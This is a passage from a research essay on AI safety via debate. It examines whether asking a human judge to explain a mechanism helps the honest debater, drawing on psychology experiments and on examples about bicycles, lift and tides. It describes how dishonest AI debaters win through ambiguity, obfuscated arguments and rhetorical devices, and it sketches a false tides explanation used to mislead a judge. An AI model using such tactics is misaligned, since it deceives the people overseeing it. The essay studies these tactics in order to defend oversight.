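Koehler reviewed these studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and attributed the effect to how people do the task. To explain why a patient might join the Peace Corps, they have to assume temporarily that the patient did, then look for details in the case history that fit. They don't do the same for the other possibilities, which then seem less likely. A simpler account is that the reasons people have just written down are the first to come to mind when they estimate the likelihood. On either account, people become more confident without learning anything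 new.

A belief that someone has explained can also outlast the evidence for it. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some people then wrote an explanation of the relationship. When the researchers revealed that they had made up the case studies, people still tended to keep the belief, and writing an explanation seemed to contribute to this. If debate judges behave the same way, refuting the evidence for a false answer may do little to change a judge's mind once the judge has explained why the answer makes sense.

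Hirt and Markman used similar materials in their first experiment, but with evidence that favoured neither side. The 307 students in the analysis read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Both had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the records showed no link between risk-taking and success. Students who then did maths problems guessed a correlation of 0.32. Those who instead explained why risk-takers might do better guessed 0.65, and those who explained why they might do worse guessed −0.17. All three groups were about equally confident in their guesses.

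### Explaining an alternative

Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their average guesses were between 0.26 and 0.33, close to those of students who had explained nothing. Explaining a second possibility removed the effect of explaining the first.

The second possibility could even favour the same side as the first. In another experiment, 548 students read about two school football teams due to play each other. Some explained both a narrow win and a convincing win for the same team, in either order. They remembered more facts in that team's favour, but their predictions were no more biased than those of students who had explained nothing. Hirt and Markman suggest that explaining a second possibility makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than they had thought, which prompts them to consider others.

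Their third experiment tested whether the alternative has to be plausible. During the 1993 baseball season, 115 fans read about the seven teams in a division of the National League. Some then explained how the Montreal Expos, one of the favourites, might win the division, and most of these fans also explained how another team might win instead. Everyone estimated the Expos' chances and rated, from 0 to 13, their confidence in their predictions about the team.

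| What people explained | Average chance given to the Expos | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 8.1 |
| An Expos win | 69% | 9.5 |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% | 7.8 |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% | 8.0 |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% | 7.5 |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% | 9.2 |

The Florida Marlins were in their first season, and new teams usually do badly. People who explained how both the Expos and the Marlins might win were almost as confident in the Expos as people who explained only an Expos win. Among all the people who explained a second team, those who thought that team less likely to win gave the Expos a better chance (*r* = .43).

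Fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win didn't rank that team significantly higher than other fans did. Instead, they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, who were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Explaining a win by a plausible rival seems to have reminded people of a strong contender they had neglected. With only about 19 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast between the Marlins and the plausible rivals is large.

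The judge in the balloon debate may find "forward" about as plausible as a Marlins win. If so, asking them to explain how the balloon could move forward might not weaken their belief in "backward" at all. They could even take their difficulty in explaining it as further evidence that "forward" is wrong.

### Finding a gap or completing a story

These results are compatible with the ones on zippers, because the experiments measured different things and set different tasks. Hirt and Markman measured how likely people thought an outcome was. They asked for factors, reasons or evidence that might help explain it, and a fan could answer by mentioning the Expos' pitchers and the team's second-place finish the year before. Nobody had to show how each step leads to a championship. Explaining a mechanism is more demanding, so people have more chances to get stuck.

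A person could also show both effects at once. After explaining why the balloon would swing backward, they might lower their rating of their own understanding from 5 to 4 and raise their confidence in "backward" from 80 to 85 per cent. They would have noticed that their explanation was incomplete, but they would also have spent several minutes thinking of reasons for their answer.

Explaining a mechanism probably raises people's confidence in their answer when they complete a story and lowers it when they find a gap. Research on imagination suggests something similar. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published as an article in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found that imagining an illness can make people think they are more likely to catch it if the illness is easy to imagine, and less likely if it is hard to imagine.

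A false belief can be easier to explain than the truth. Suppose someone thinks that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. If asked for a mechanism, they can say that the Earth's orbit is slightly oval and that things get warmer closer to a source of heat. Every step seems to follow, so they may become more confident in the belief.

The true explanation of the seasons is harder to give. The Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans toward the Sun for part of the year. Sunlight then strikes that hemisphere more directly, which concentrates it on a smaller area, and the days are longer. Someone who remembers only that the seasons have to do with a tilt may get stuck on why a tilt would matter, and lose confidence in a correct answer. Someone who believes that the seasons depend on the Earth's distance from the Sun would be troubled to remember that the Earth is closest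 to the Sun in early January, or that Australia has its summer during the European winter, but they could finish their explanation without thinking of either fact.

*Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes experiments by Shane Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang that fit this account. Participants rated statements, explained in detail what each one meant and why they had given it that rating, and then rated the statements again. Explaining made participants less impressed by statements that sound profound but mean little. It did not reduce their belief in scientific-sounding nonsense or fake news headlines.

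Littrell suggests that people find a flaw only if they already know something about the subject or if the wording sounds suspicious. Someone trying to explain an empty slogan can discover that they have nothing to write, but they need to know some physics to notice that a sentence about physics is nonsense. Half of the participants saw the statements attributed to experts or other authorities. In some cases, even after explaining, people found false claims from those sources nearly as convincing as true claims from anonymous ones.

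These experiments asked people both to explain and to list reasons, so asking only for a mechanism might have worked better. Each experiment also had only 112 to 143 people and could have missed a modest drop in belief. But they measured belief in false claims before and after an explanation, which few other studies have done. The claims people still believed afterward were also the kind a dishonest debater would be likely to make.

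An effect as large as the baseball experiment's would matter a great deal in a debate. Explaining an Expos win raised the average probability people gave it from 46 to 69 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If explaining the balloon's motion had the same effect on a judge who began at 80 per cent for "backward", they would rise to 91 per cent. An argument that multiplied the odds of "forward", the true answer, by 6 would then bring them to only 37 per cent for "forward", even if they gave it full weight, compared with 60 per cent if they had not been asked to explain.

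The real increase would probably be smaller, because a judge who already favours "backward" has presumably thought of reasons for it before anyone asks. Knowledge of the subject also seems to weaken the effect somewhat. Among fans who explained an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos a lower chance (*r* = −.41).

### Explanation fiends and foes

Whether people get stuck also depends on the person. *Explanation Fiends and Foes* (Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues, 2013), a separate paper from the one on political extremism, examined how explanations affect what shoppers want to buy. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. High scorers tended to be "explanation fiends", who wanted detailed explanations, while low scorers tended to be "explanation foes", who were put off by detail.

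*Consumers differ in desire for explanation, new study says* (2012), a press release from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes the four experiments. In the first, 127 people read explanations of four products at four levels of detail. Low scorers felt they understood a product better when the explanation was less detailed, while high scorers felt they understood it best with the most detail. In the second, 223 people chose between a cheap generic product and a premium one with an extra feature. Low scorers found the premium product most attractive when the explanation of its feature was superficial, but high scorers liked it more as detail increased. The third experiment showed that only details about how a product works had these opposite effects.

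In the last experiment, participants read a shallow explanation of a product, and some then had to explain the product themselves. Low scorers began with a strong sense of understanding, which collapsed when they tried to explain the product. The average price they were willing to pay dropped from $8 to less than $6. High scorers were more cautious about their understanding from the start, and explaining the product didn't change their ratings. But the price they were willing to pay rose from less than $6 to about $8.50.

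High scorers therefore came to value a product more without feeling that they understood it any better. Perhaps working out how it could do its job convinced them that it would. That would be another case of completing a story. But a price also reflects how much someone wants a product, so it is only a rough guide to what they believe. The researchers also couldn't assign people to be reflective, so high scorers may have known more about the products and written better explanations.

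If the two groups were about equally large, the average price across everyone would barely have changed. Opposite effects could also have cancelled out in the failed replications on political policies, if explaining made some people more moderate and others more extreme. Researchers would have to test for this, though, since it isn't usually the reason for a null result.

These findings complicate the use of mechanism requests in debates. We would probably want a judge who thinks carefully, but such a judge may be less likely to lose confidence when asked to explain a mechanism. If they can construct a good explanation for a false answer, they may come to favor that answer more. A less reflective judge may lose confidence more easily, but presumably in true answers as well.

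### Explanations from someone else

People who can't fully explain something themselves can still accept someone else's explanation. Tešić and Hahn note that research has consistently found that giving people an explanation of something makes them more confident in it. They also note that simplicity is one of the features that make an explanation easier to believe, but a false explanation can also be simple.

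In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) tested whether learners can tell a true explanation from a false one. They made two short videos about force. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate and that a golf ball slows down because of friction. The other presented the common misconception that a moving object stores force, and said that the ball stops when its stored force runs out. Both videos were a little over two minutes long and had the same visuals and narrator.

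The participants were 149 first-semester students training to be elementary teachers at a German university. Most had not taken physics in their last three years of school. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one video. Before and after watching it, students took a multiple-choice test in which some options were correct and others matched the misconception. Correct knowledge and misconceptions were scored separately, each from 0 to 1. After the video, students also answered ten questions about whether it was correct and clear, whether they understood force, and whether they needed further teaching. Averages on these questions can range from 1 to 5, where 1 is the strongest belief that one has understood.

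| Measure | False video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions before | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Misconceptions after | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Correct knowledge before | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Correct knowledge after | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Belief that one has understood (1 is strongest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

Students learned what their video taught them, and the two groups were equally satisfied. The difference in how strongly the groups believed they understood the topic could easily be due to chance, although Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the false video to produce a stronger belief because the misconception fits everyday experience. Given the spread of answers, any true increase from the false video was probably less than a fifth of a point.

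The students answered the questions about their understanding only after watching, so we can't tell how much either video raised their confidence in it. They may also have trusted the false video because it was part of a university study, but people often have some reason to trust an explainer outside a study too. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer mention a German video on YouTube that suggests a car "has got a lot of force". By June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

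Causal vocabulary may itself make a bad argument more convincing. Schoenherr and Thomson (2021), in *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations*, had people judge whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically from the premises. Some arguments used mechanistic terms, such as "force" and "cause", and others used terms for intentions, such as "wants". People generally judged the mechanistic arguments to be more valid. They were especially overconfident in their judgements of invalid mechanistic arguments and of valid arguments about intentions, so mechanistic terms don't simply make people more confident in every judgement.

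Schoenherr and Thomson also describe earlier research in which people read circular explanations of human behaviour, some with irrelevant neuroscience added. Novices found the explanations more believable with the neuroscience, while experts were more likely to ignore it. A judge in an AI debate will often be in the position of a novice.

### Explanations from AI systems

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short explanation, or only a statement of how sure the model was. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

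People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But long explanations didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by calculating how often a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

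This seems to conflict with the shopping experiments, in which more detail lowered some people's sense of understanding. But the language models' explanations contained reasons to accept an answer, while the product descriptions described a mechanism in increasing detail. Steyvers and colleagues also report averages across all participants, so some people may still have found the long explanations off-putting.

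Most participants knew too little to check what they read. On the multiple-choice questions, they could give their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to which answers were doubtful. They scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, compared with about 0.6 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. People did better when an explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that a low-confidence answer began with a statement of uncertainty. This improvement depends on the stated uncertainty accurately reflecting the model's internal confidence.

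The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than current models. Newer models write better explanations of correct answers and presumably more convincing explanations of wrong ones, so the effect may now be larger or smaller.

An AI system's explanation may not help people spot an error, even when they have what they need to do so. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed 160 people colour pictures, with a question about each and an AI system's answer. Half of the participants also saw the system's explanation. Without telling the participants, the researchers had given the system greyscale versions of some pictures, choosing cases where this made it answer wrongly. For example, it said that a summer scene showed autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it had no information about the colour of either.

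Sieker and colleagues expected explanations to help people notice that the system couldn't detect colour. Instead, people who saw explanations generally rated the system as more competent, whether or not its answers were right. Participants rated the system's abilities rather than their own understanding, and the systems tested were small and built for this kind of task. But the result agrees with earlier research the team cites, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, correct or not.

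In Aslanov and Felmer's experiment, the students who most overrated their ability to explain were those who had asked ChatGPT questions. An explanation from an AI system can therefore recreate the illusion that asking people to explain a mechanism is meant to remove.

When someone can't explain a mechanism, the next person to speak can supply an explanation, true or false. Nobody in the video experiment had tried to explain force before watching, so we don't know whether people who have just got stuck examine the next explanation more critically or accept it with relief. A judge who can't say what pushes the balloon backward may begin to doubt that it moves that way. But if they then hear that the balloon's inertia holds it still while the car moves forward around it, they may end up more confident that it moves backward than they were at the start.

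## How a debater could ask a judge for a mechanism

A researcher who asks people to explain how a zipper works can choose who explains what and leave them alone to do it, but a debater has an opponent waiting to reply. The debater could ask the judge to write out the steps of the mechanism, or ask the opponent for them while the judge reads. The rules of the debate could also require the judge to write them before either side argues.

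One question that shows how these would work is which way a cyclist first turns the handlebars to begin a left turn. The cyclist briefly turns them to the right, although the intuitive answer is left. Jones (2006), in *The stability of the bicycle*, remarks that almost everyone can ride a bicycle but apparently nobody knows how they do it.

### Asking the judge

Suppose the judge favours "left". The honest debater asks them to write down how turning the handlebars left leads to a left turn, with each step causing the next. The judge might write:

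1. The rider turns the handlebars left.
2. The front wheel points left, so the bicycle starts to go left.
3. The bicycle leans left, into the turn.
4. The lean stops the rider from falling outward, so the bicycle can follow the curve.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because nothing in the chain makes the bicycle lean left. When the wheels move left, the rider's body tends to keep going straight, so the bicycle tips to the right. Someone standing on a rug tips the same way if a friend pulls the rug to the left.

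The judge may not notice the break. They have seen cyclists lean left in left turns, so step 3 looks like a fact that needs no cause. The honest debater should therefore ask a narrower question next: once the wheels have moved left, which way does the rider tip? This serves the same purpose as the diagnostic question in the 2002 procedure.

If the judge gets stuck, the honest debater can supply the missing step. *Bicycle Dynamics and Control* (Åström, Klein and Lennartsson, 2005) describes how a rider starts a left turn. When the rider pushes the handlebars slightly to the right, the wheels track to the right and the ground pushes sideways on the tyres. That force acts far below the rider's weight, so it tips the bicycle left. The tilt makes the front wheel turn left, and the bicycle curves left. Riders call the initial push countersteering.

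Åström and colleagues also simulated a rider who keeps pushing the handlebars one way. The bicycle first moves slightly in the direction of the push, then curves the other way. The lean and the steering angle both settle at about 8 degrees in that direction. So a rider can push right throughout and still see the front wheel pointing left for most of the turn, which may be why people sincerely report that they steer left.

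The judge might defend their chain by saying that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope and pulls the bicycle over. Turning the handlebars does produce a gyroscopic torque on the frame. But *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues, 2011) reports that this torque generally has little effect on the lean, because the front wheel is light compared with the bicycle and rider. The torque also works against the judge's answer, since turning a forward-rolling wheel to the left tips the frame to the right.

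A better reply is that the rider leans left. Åström and colleagues accept that leaning without countersteering is enough for gentle manoeuvres such as routine lane changes, though not for fast ones. But a leaning rider can push only against the bicycle. Kooijman and colleagues explain that when someone riding without hands bends their upper body to the left, the bicycle tilts right and the handlebars initially turn right. So a left turn that begins with a lean may also begin with the handlebars turning right. An honest debater would still do better to specify at the start that the rider is steering by hand, because the debate could otherwise become an argument about leaning.

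The honest debater can also offer a test that the judge can understand without following the mechanics. For the video *Most People Don't Know How Bikes Work* (Veritasium, 2021), Derek Muller used a bicycle whose handlebars he could lock so that they turned only one way. Cycling Weekly's *Does this video prove that most people don't know how bikes work?* reports that turning left was essentially impossible without first steering slightly right. A judge who has just failed to explain what makes a bicycle lean may accept this result more readily, but no experiment has shown this.

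Wilbur Wright, who owned a bicycle shop with his brother, tried something similar. Åström and colleagues quote his account of asking dozens of riders how they turn left. Almost all said they turned the handlebars to the left. When Wright questioned them further, some agreed that they first turned the handlebars a little to the right. This is encouraging, but Wright knew the answer, and his further questions may have suggested it. He also doesn't say how many changed their minds.

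This requires the judge to be able to write back, but in the original proposal for AI debate, the judge only reads. In Irving and Askell's informal trial, the honest debater never learned what the judge had misunderstood. A written chain would help with that problem, because the honest debater could see at once that the trouble was in step 3.

Unfortunately, the dishonest debater can see it too. If they speak next, they can fill the gap with "the rider leans" before the honest debater has explained anything. The rules could give the next turn to whoever made the request, but the dishonest debater would have to get the same privilege.

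The judge may also answer with a reason, such as "I've ridden a bicycle for thirty years and I turn left by steering left." Many of Yılmaz's students did much the same. The debater can ask again, but each attempt takes time. Training would involve far more debates than people could judge, so an AI judge would probably have to answer most requests.

### Asking the opponent

The honest debater could instead ask the opponent how turning the handlebars left makes the bicycle lean left. The judge doesn't have to write anything, and the debate can keep its usual form. But the judge has to notice a gap in someone else's explanation. The research on the illusion had people explain things themselves, so it doesn't show whether watching the opponent get stuck would lower the judge's rating of their own understanding. The judge could conclude only that the opponent is bad at explaining.

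A dishonest debater can avoid getting stuck by being vague. Suppose they say that "cyclists turn the handlebars left to go left". This is true of most of the turn but false of its first moment, which is what the question is about. If the honest debater asks for evidence, the dishonest debater can describe cyclists in the middle of a turn with their front wheels pointing left. If the honest debater objects that this has nothing to do with the first moment, the dishonest debater can say they meant the first moment all along. The judge has to remember exactly what each side said to notice that the claim has changed meaning.

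In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. As a remedy, they proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy knows what the opponent believed and intended at that point, but not what anyone has said since.

In the bicycle debate, the honest debater would go back to a copy of the opponent that had just made the claim about cyclists and ask whether the claim covers the first tenth of a second of the turn. The copy doesn't know which answer will be useful later. If it says yes, the honest debater can attack the claim as false, and if it says no, they can point out that the claim doesn't answer the question. If the opponent later contradicts the copy, the honest debater can show the judge both statements. The questioning takes place outside the main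 debate, so the judge has to read only the answers that a debater quotes.

Barnes and Christiano showed that cross-examination also makes the formal version of debate more powerful. It extends the problems that perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The judge could never read such a proof, but the debaters can force each other to commit to every line and can then examine the line in dispute.

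A debater could use this procedure to ask for a mechanism. The honest debater could ask one copy which way the wheels move when the rider turns the handlebars left, a second copy which way the rider tips when the wheels move that way, and a third copy which way a cyclist leans in a left turn. Accurate answers would be that the wheels move left, the rider tips right, and the cyclist leans left. The dishonest debater would then have to explain how a rider who has tipped right comes to lean left. A copy could lie about one of the steps, but it wouldn't know what the other copies had said.

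It is not clear how well this works with people. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that more recent human debate experiments such as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* haven't used cross-examination. It lists replicating the benefit of cross-examination as an open problem. This is difficult because experimenters can't copy a person's state of mind. Barnes and Christiano suggested that a teammate who had left the room could stand in for the copy, but they had not tested this.

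*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about what people achieve by questioning an AI system without such a procedure. In its first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was wrong for one of the four. Of the 192 people, 72 got that question right. In 20 of those 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had given the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, or had worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions.

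Questioning can expose a wrong answer, but Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably wouldn't work against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent. Cross-examination has the same limit, because copies of a debater that all give the same false explanation won't contradict one another. A dishonest debater can also answer a request for a mechanism with an explanation so long that the honest debater can't find the flaw in it. AISI mentions such obfuscated arguments as another way dishonest debaters won in the early experiments.

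### Asking before anyone argues

The rules could have every judge choose an answer, say how likely it is to be right, and write out the mechanism before the debate starts. Neither debater would control the timing. The judge also couldn't borrow an explanation from anyone, so what they write would be a fairer test of what they know.

However, nobody yet knows which step will decide the debate. A judge given a general instruction to explain how a cyclist turns left might write only "the rider steers left and the bicycle goes left", and a questionnaire won't include a follow-up question about what makes the bicycle lean. Many questions also have no mechanism that a judge could be expected to describe, such as which of two translations is more accurate.

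The judge might also be explaining a false answer before hearing any case for the true one. This could make them more confident in the false answer, just as Hirt and Markman's baseball fans became more confident in an Expos win after explaining one.

The rules could reduce this risk by having the judge explain how each answer might be correct. But a judge who couldn't explain how turning the handlebars right leads to a left turn might find the answer "right" even more absurd, so the debaters could write these first explanations instead.

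Recchia and colleagues tried something close to this in their experiment with GPT-3.5. Before the conversation, half of the people read an argument for each answer, both written by an AI model. On average, these readers' odds on the model's preferred answer grew by a factor of about 3, compared with about 5 for everyone else. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

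The arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall. People who read them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people who didn't, while GPT-3.5 alone was right on 75 per cent of the questions. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, partly because trusting the model gave the right answer on three questions out of four. They read explanations instead of writing them, so the experiment shows the value of hearing both sides early rather than the value of being asked for a mechanism.

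### When the judge's explanation seems complete

The bicycle is a favourable case for the debater because the judge's explanation includes a step with no cause. The debater would find it much harder to shake the judge's confidence in an explanation that gives a cause for every step but gets one of them wrong.

Many people have learned that air passing over an aircraft's wing reaches the back edge at the same time as air passing under it. This is part of a false explanation of lift, which NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* sets out. According to this explanation, the top of the wing is curved and therefore longer than the bottom, so air going over it must move faster to meet the air from below at the back edge. By Bernoulli's equation, faster air has lower pressure, so the higher pressure underneath pushes the wing up.

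A judge who knows this account can recite the whole of it without sensing that anything is missing. Pilots may be especially fluent in it, since AVweb's *Theories Of Lift* says they probably heard it in ground school. If the honest debater asks for a mechanism, the judge will give this account and may be more confident afterwards.

The false step is the claim that the two streams of air must meet. Nothing makes them do so, and NASA explains that the air on top arrives first. The other steps are partly or wholly right. Air moves faster over the top of a wing that is producing lift, and the pressure there is lower. NASA suggests that the theory is appealing because so much of it is correct.

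A calculation shows how much damage the one false step does. According to Bernoulli's equation, the difference in pressure between the bottom and top of the wing is roughly

Δ*p* = ½*ρ*(*v*²ₜₒₚ − *v*²ᵦₒₜₜₒₘ),

where *ρ* is the density of the air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and *v* is its speed. Take a light aircraft of 1,100 kilograms with 16 square metres of wing, flying at 50 metres per second. If the top of the wing is 2 per cent longer than the bottom and the streams have to meet, the air on top moves at 51 metres per second. The pressure difference is then about 62 pascals, but the aircraft needs about 670 to stay up. For equal transit to provide that much lift, the top surface would have to be about 20 per cent longer than the bottom. These are round figures, but they agree with NASA's statement that the theory predicts much less lift than wings really produce.

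The honest debater therefore needs a more pointed question, such as "What makes the two streams arrive together?", which the judge probably can't answer. The debater could also ask how aircraft fly upside down, when the longer surface is underneath, or why a paper aeroplane flies with flat wings. NASA gives both examples, and a judge can check them against things they have seen. The honest debater can then explain that the wing turns the passing air downward, and the air pushes the wing up.

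But by this stage the honest debater is giving an ordinary refutation. They have found the false step and produced evidence against it, which they could have done without asking the judge to explain anything. Asking might still help the debater find out which account of lift the judge believes.

### An experiment with checking questions

The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions written by an AI model could help people check that model's answers. It is the closest published experiment to a debater asking a judge for a mechanism.

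Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In fact, 75 per cent were correct. Half also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Everyone then gave a new probability, researched online without AI for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability.

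People with the checking questions were right 73 per cent of the time, and people without them 74 per cent (*p* = 0.19). Judging by the spread of scores, the questions are unlikely to have improved accuracy on this material by more than about one percentage point. Among the first 67 participants, those with the questions did slightly but significantly worse. There was no such difference among the remaining 39, who had somewhat different instructions and earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten other people, who never saw GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73 per cent, though their scores varied widely.

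In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since over the whole procedure their odds on its answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. The checking questions didn't improve this ability, because people who had them moved toward wrong answers as much as the other group did and toward right answers less.

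The quality of the questions was part of the problem. For the items GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged that only 39 per cent of its checking questions, and 55 per cent of those it had labelled high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. Participants also tended to treat a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

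Checking questions differ from a mechanism request. One was about the exact meaning of the Lojban word *klaku*, which a person can look up without explaining anything. Participants had the internet and GPT-4's explanation, so they weren't testing what they could produce from memory. Nobody argued for the other answer, and the researchers didn't ask people to rate their understanding. The result shows that giving people a sensible-looking way to examine an answer may not make them better at rejecting it, but it doesn't show that a mechanism request would fail.

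It also shows a limit to what making people feel they understand less could achieve. Participants knew little about surgery or Lojban, and most of their confidence in a wrong answer probably came from trusting GPT-4. One person wrote that their research on a legal question hadn't brought them close to understanding the answer, but they still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answer because they thought AI is right more often than not. Asking this person for a mechanism could only have shown them that they didn't understand the question, which they already knew.

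## Whether the request favours the true answer

Doubt alone can't reverse a verdict. A judge whose confidence in "backward" falls from 80 to 60 per cent still rules for "backward", and one who loses all confidence is at 50 per cent and has to guess. But a less confident judge is easier to persuade, so the arguments that follow a mechanism request matter more. The request therefore favours the true answer only if the honest debater then has the better arguments.

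### How doubt can change a verdict

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge assigns a false answer a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is a convenient measure of confidence because it is zero at 50 per cent. If asking the judge to explain the mechanism halves the log-odds, the odds fall to their square root, 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67 per cent.

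The honest debater then gives arguments that favour the truth by 3 to 1. These leave the false answer at odds of 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent, and the honest debater wins. Without the request, the same arguments would have left it at 4 to 3, or 57 per cent, and the dishonest debater would have won.

More generally, let *O* be the judge's odds on their first answer, *k* the fraction of the log-odds that remains after the request, and *L* the strength of the later arguments against that answer. Then

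final odds on the first answer = *O*ᵏ / *L*.

The request changes the verdict only when *L* lies between *O*ᵏ and *O* (between 2 and 4 in this example), where the argument would fail without the request but succeed with it. If the request cuts the log-odds by only a tenth, the range shrinks to between about 3.5 and 4.

The table gives the judge's final confidence in the answer they started with. Below 50 per cent, the verdict changes.

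| Later arguments against the first answer | No request | Log-odds cut by a tenth | Log-odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 73% | 70% | 57% |
| 3 to 1 | 57% | 54% | 40% |
| 3.7 to 1 | 52% | 48% | 35% |
| 5 to 1 | 44% | 41% | 29% |

No published study seems to have measured *k* for a mechanism request. A cut of a tenth is close to how much people's positions changed in the first policy experiment of 2013. But that experiment measured attitudes, and larger replications found little or no change.

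The order also matters. If the judge hears the 3-to-1 arguments before explaining the mechanism, their confidence in the false answer falls from 57 to 54 per cent and the verdict doesn't change. A debater who plans to ask the judge for an explanation should therefore do so before making their best argument.

### When the dishonest debater asks

The calculation is the same whether the judge's first answer is true or false. If the judge gives the true answer 80 per cent, the dishonest debater can halve the judge's log-odds by asking for the mechanism, then present arguments that favour the false answer by 3 to 1. The judge ends at 40 per cent for the truth and decides wrongly. Without the request, the same arguments would have left the judge at 57 per cent.

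In a debate about how many high tides most coasts have each day, the judge might remember from school that there are two. The dishonest debater could ask what raises the water on the side of the Earth that faces away from the Moon, and the judge might have no idea. The dishonest debater could then say that the Moon pulls the sea into a bulge on the near side and that the Earth turns once a day, so each coast passes through the bulge once. This account is short and easy to picture, and it is wrong only because it leaves out the bulge on the far side.

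The true explanation is harder to follow. The Moon pulls most strongly on the near water, less on the solid Earth and least on the far water. It therefore pulls the near water away from the Earth, and the Earth away from the far water, which leaves a second bulge on the far side. A judge who has just failed to explain the far bulge may find the simpler story more convincing.

The rules of a debate can't let only the honest debater ask the judge for an explanation, because the debate is meant to find out which debater is honest. If training rewards both debaters for winning, each will learn to ask whenever the judge leans toward the other side and seems unable to explain why. The request can therefore improve accuracy only if the honest debater more often has an argument strong enough to take advantage of the judge's doubt.

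The request still favours neither the true answer nor the false one if explaining raises the judge's confidence, as it did for the baseball fans. Later arguments would then have to be stronger to change the verdict, which would hurt whichever debater had made the request.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested other tactics that either side can use. They used a language model to help write debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side also used a rhetorical device, such as professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, a device moved verdicts about 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

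These devices had no built-in connection to the truth, whereas a mechanism request at least directs attention to how something works. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge in the intended direction, so the same devices might have less effect on average. But the experiment shows that an opponent doesn't necessarily cancel out a tactic that makes a judge easier to persuade.

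### When a less confident judge is more accurate

A judge can be right to be confident. Suppose 100 judges are each 80 per cent confident in their first answer, and 80 of them are right. Also suppose the later arguments favour the other answer by 3 to 1 in 30 per cent of the debates where the first answer is wrong and in 10 per cent of those where it is right. Arguments of that strength should appear three times as often when the first answer is wrong. A request that halves the judges' initial log-odds changes the verdict in every debate with such arguments, correcting 6 verdicts and spoiling 8.

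If only 50 of the 100 judges had begun with the right answer, the same request would correct 15 verdicts and spoil 5. The gains and losses would be equal if 75 had begun with the right answer. So the request harms judges whose confidence is accurate, and can help those who are overconfident or who give opposing arguments too little weight.

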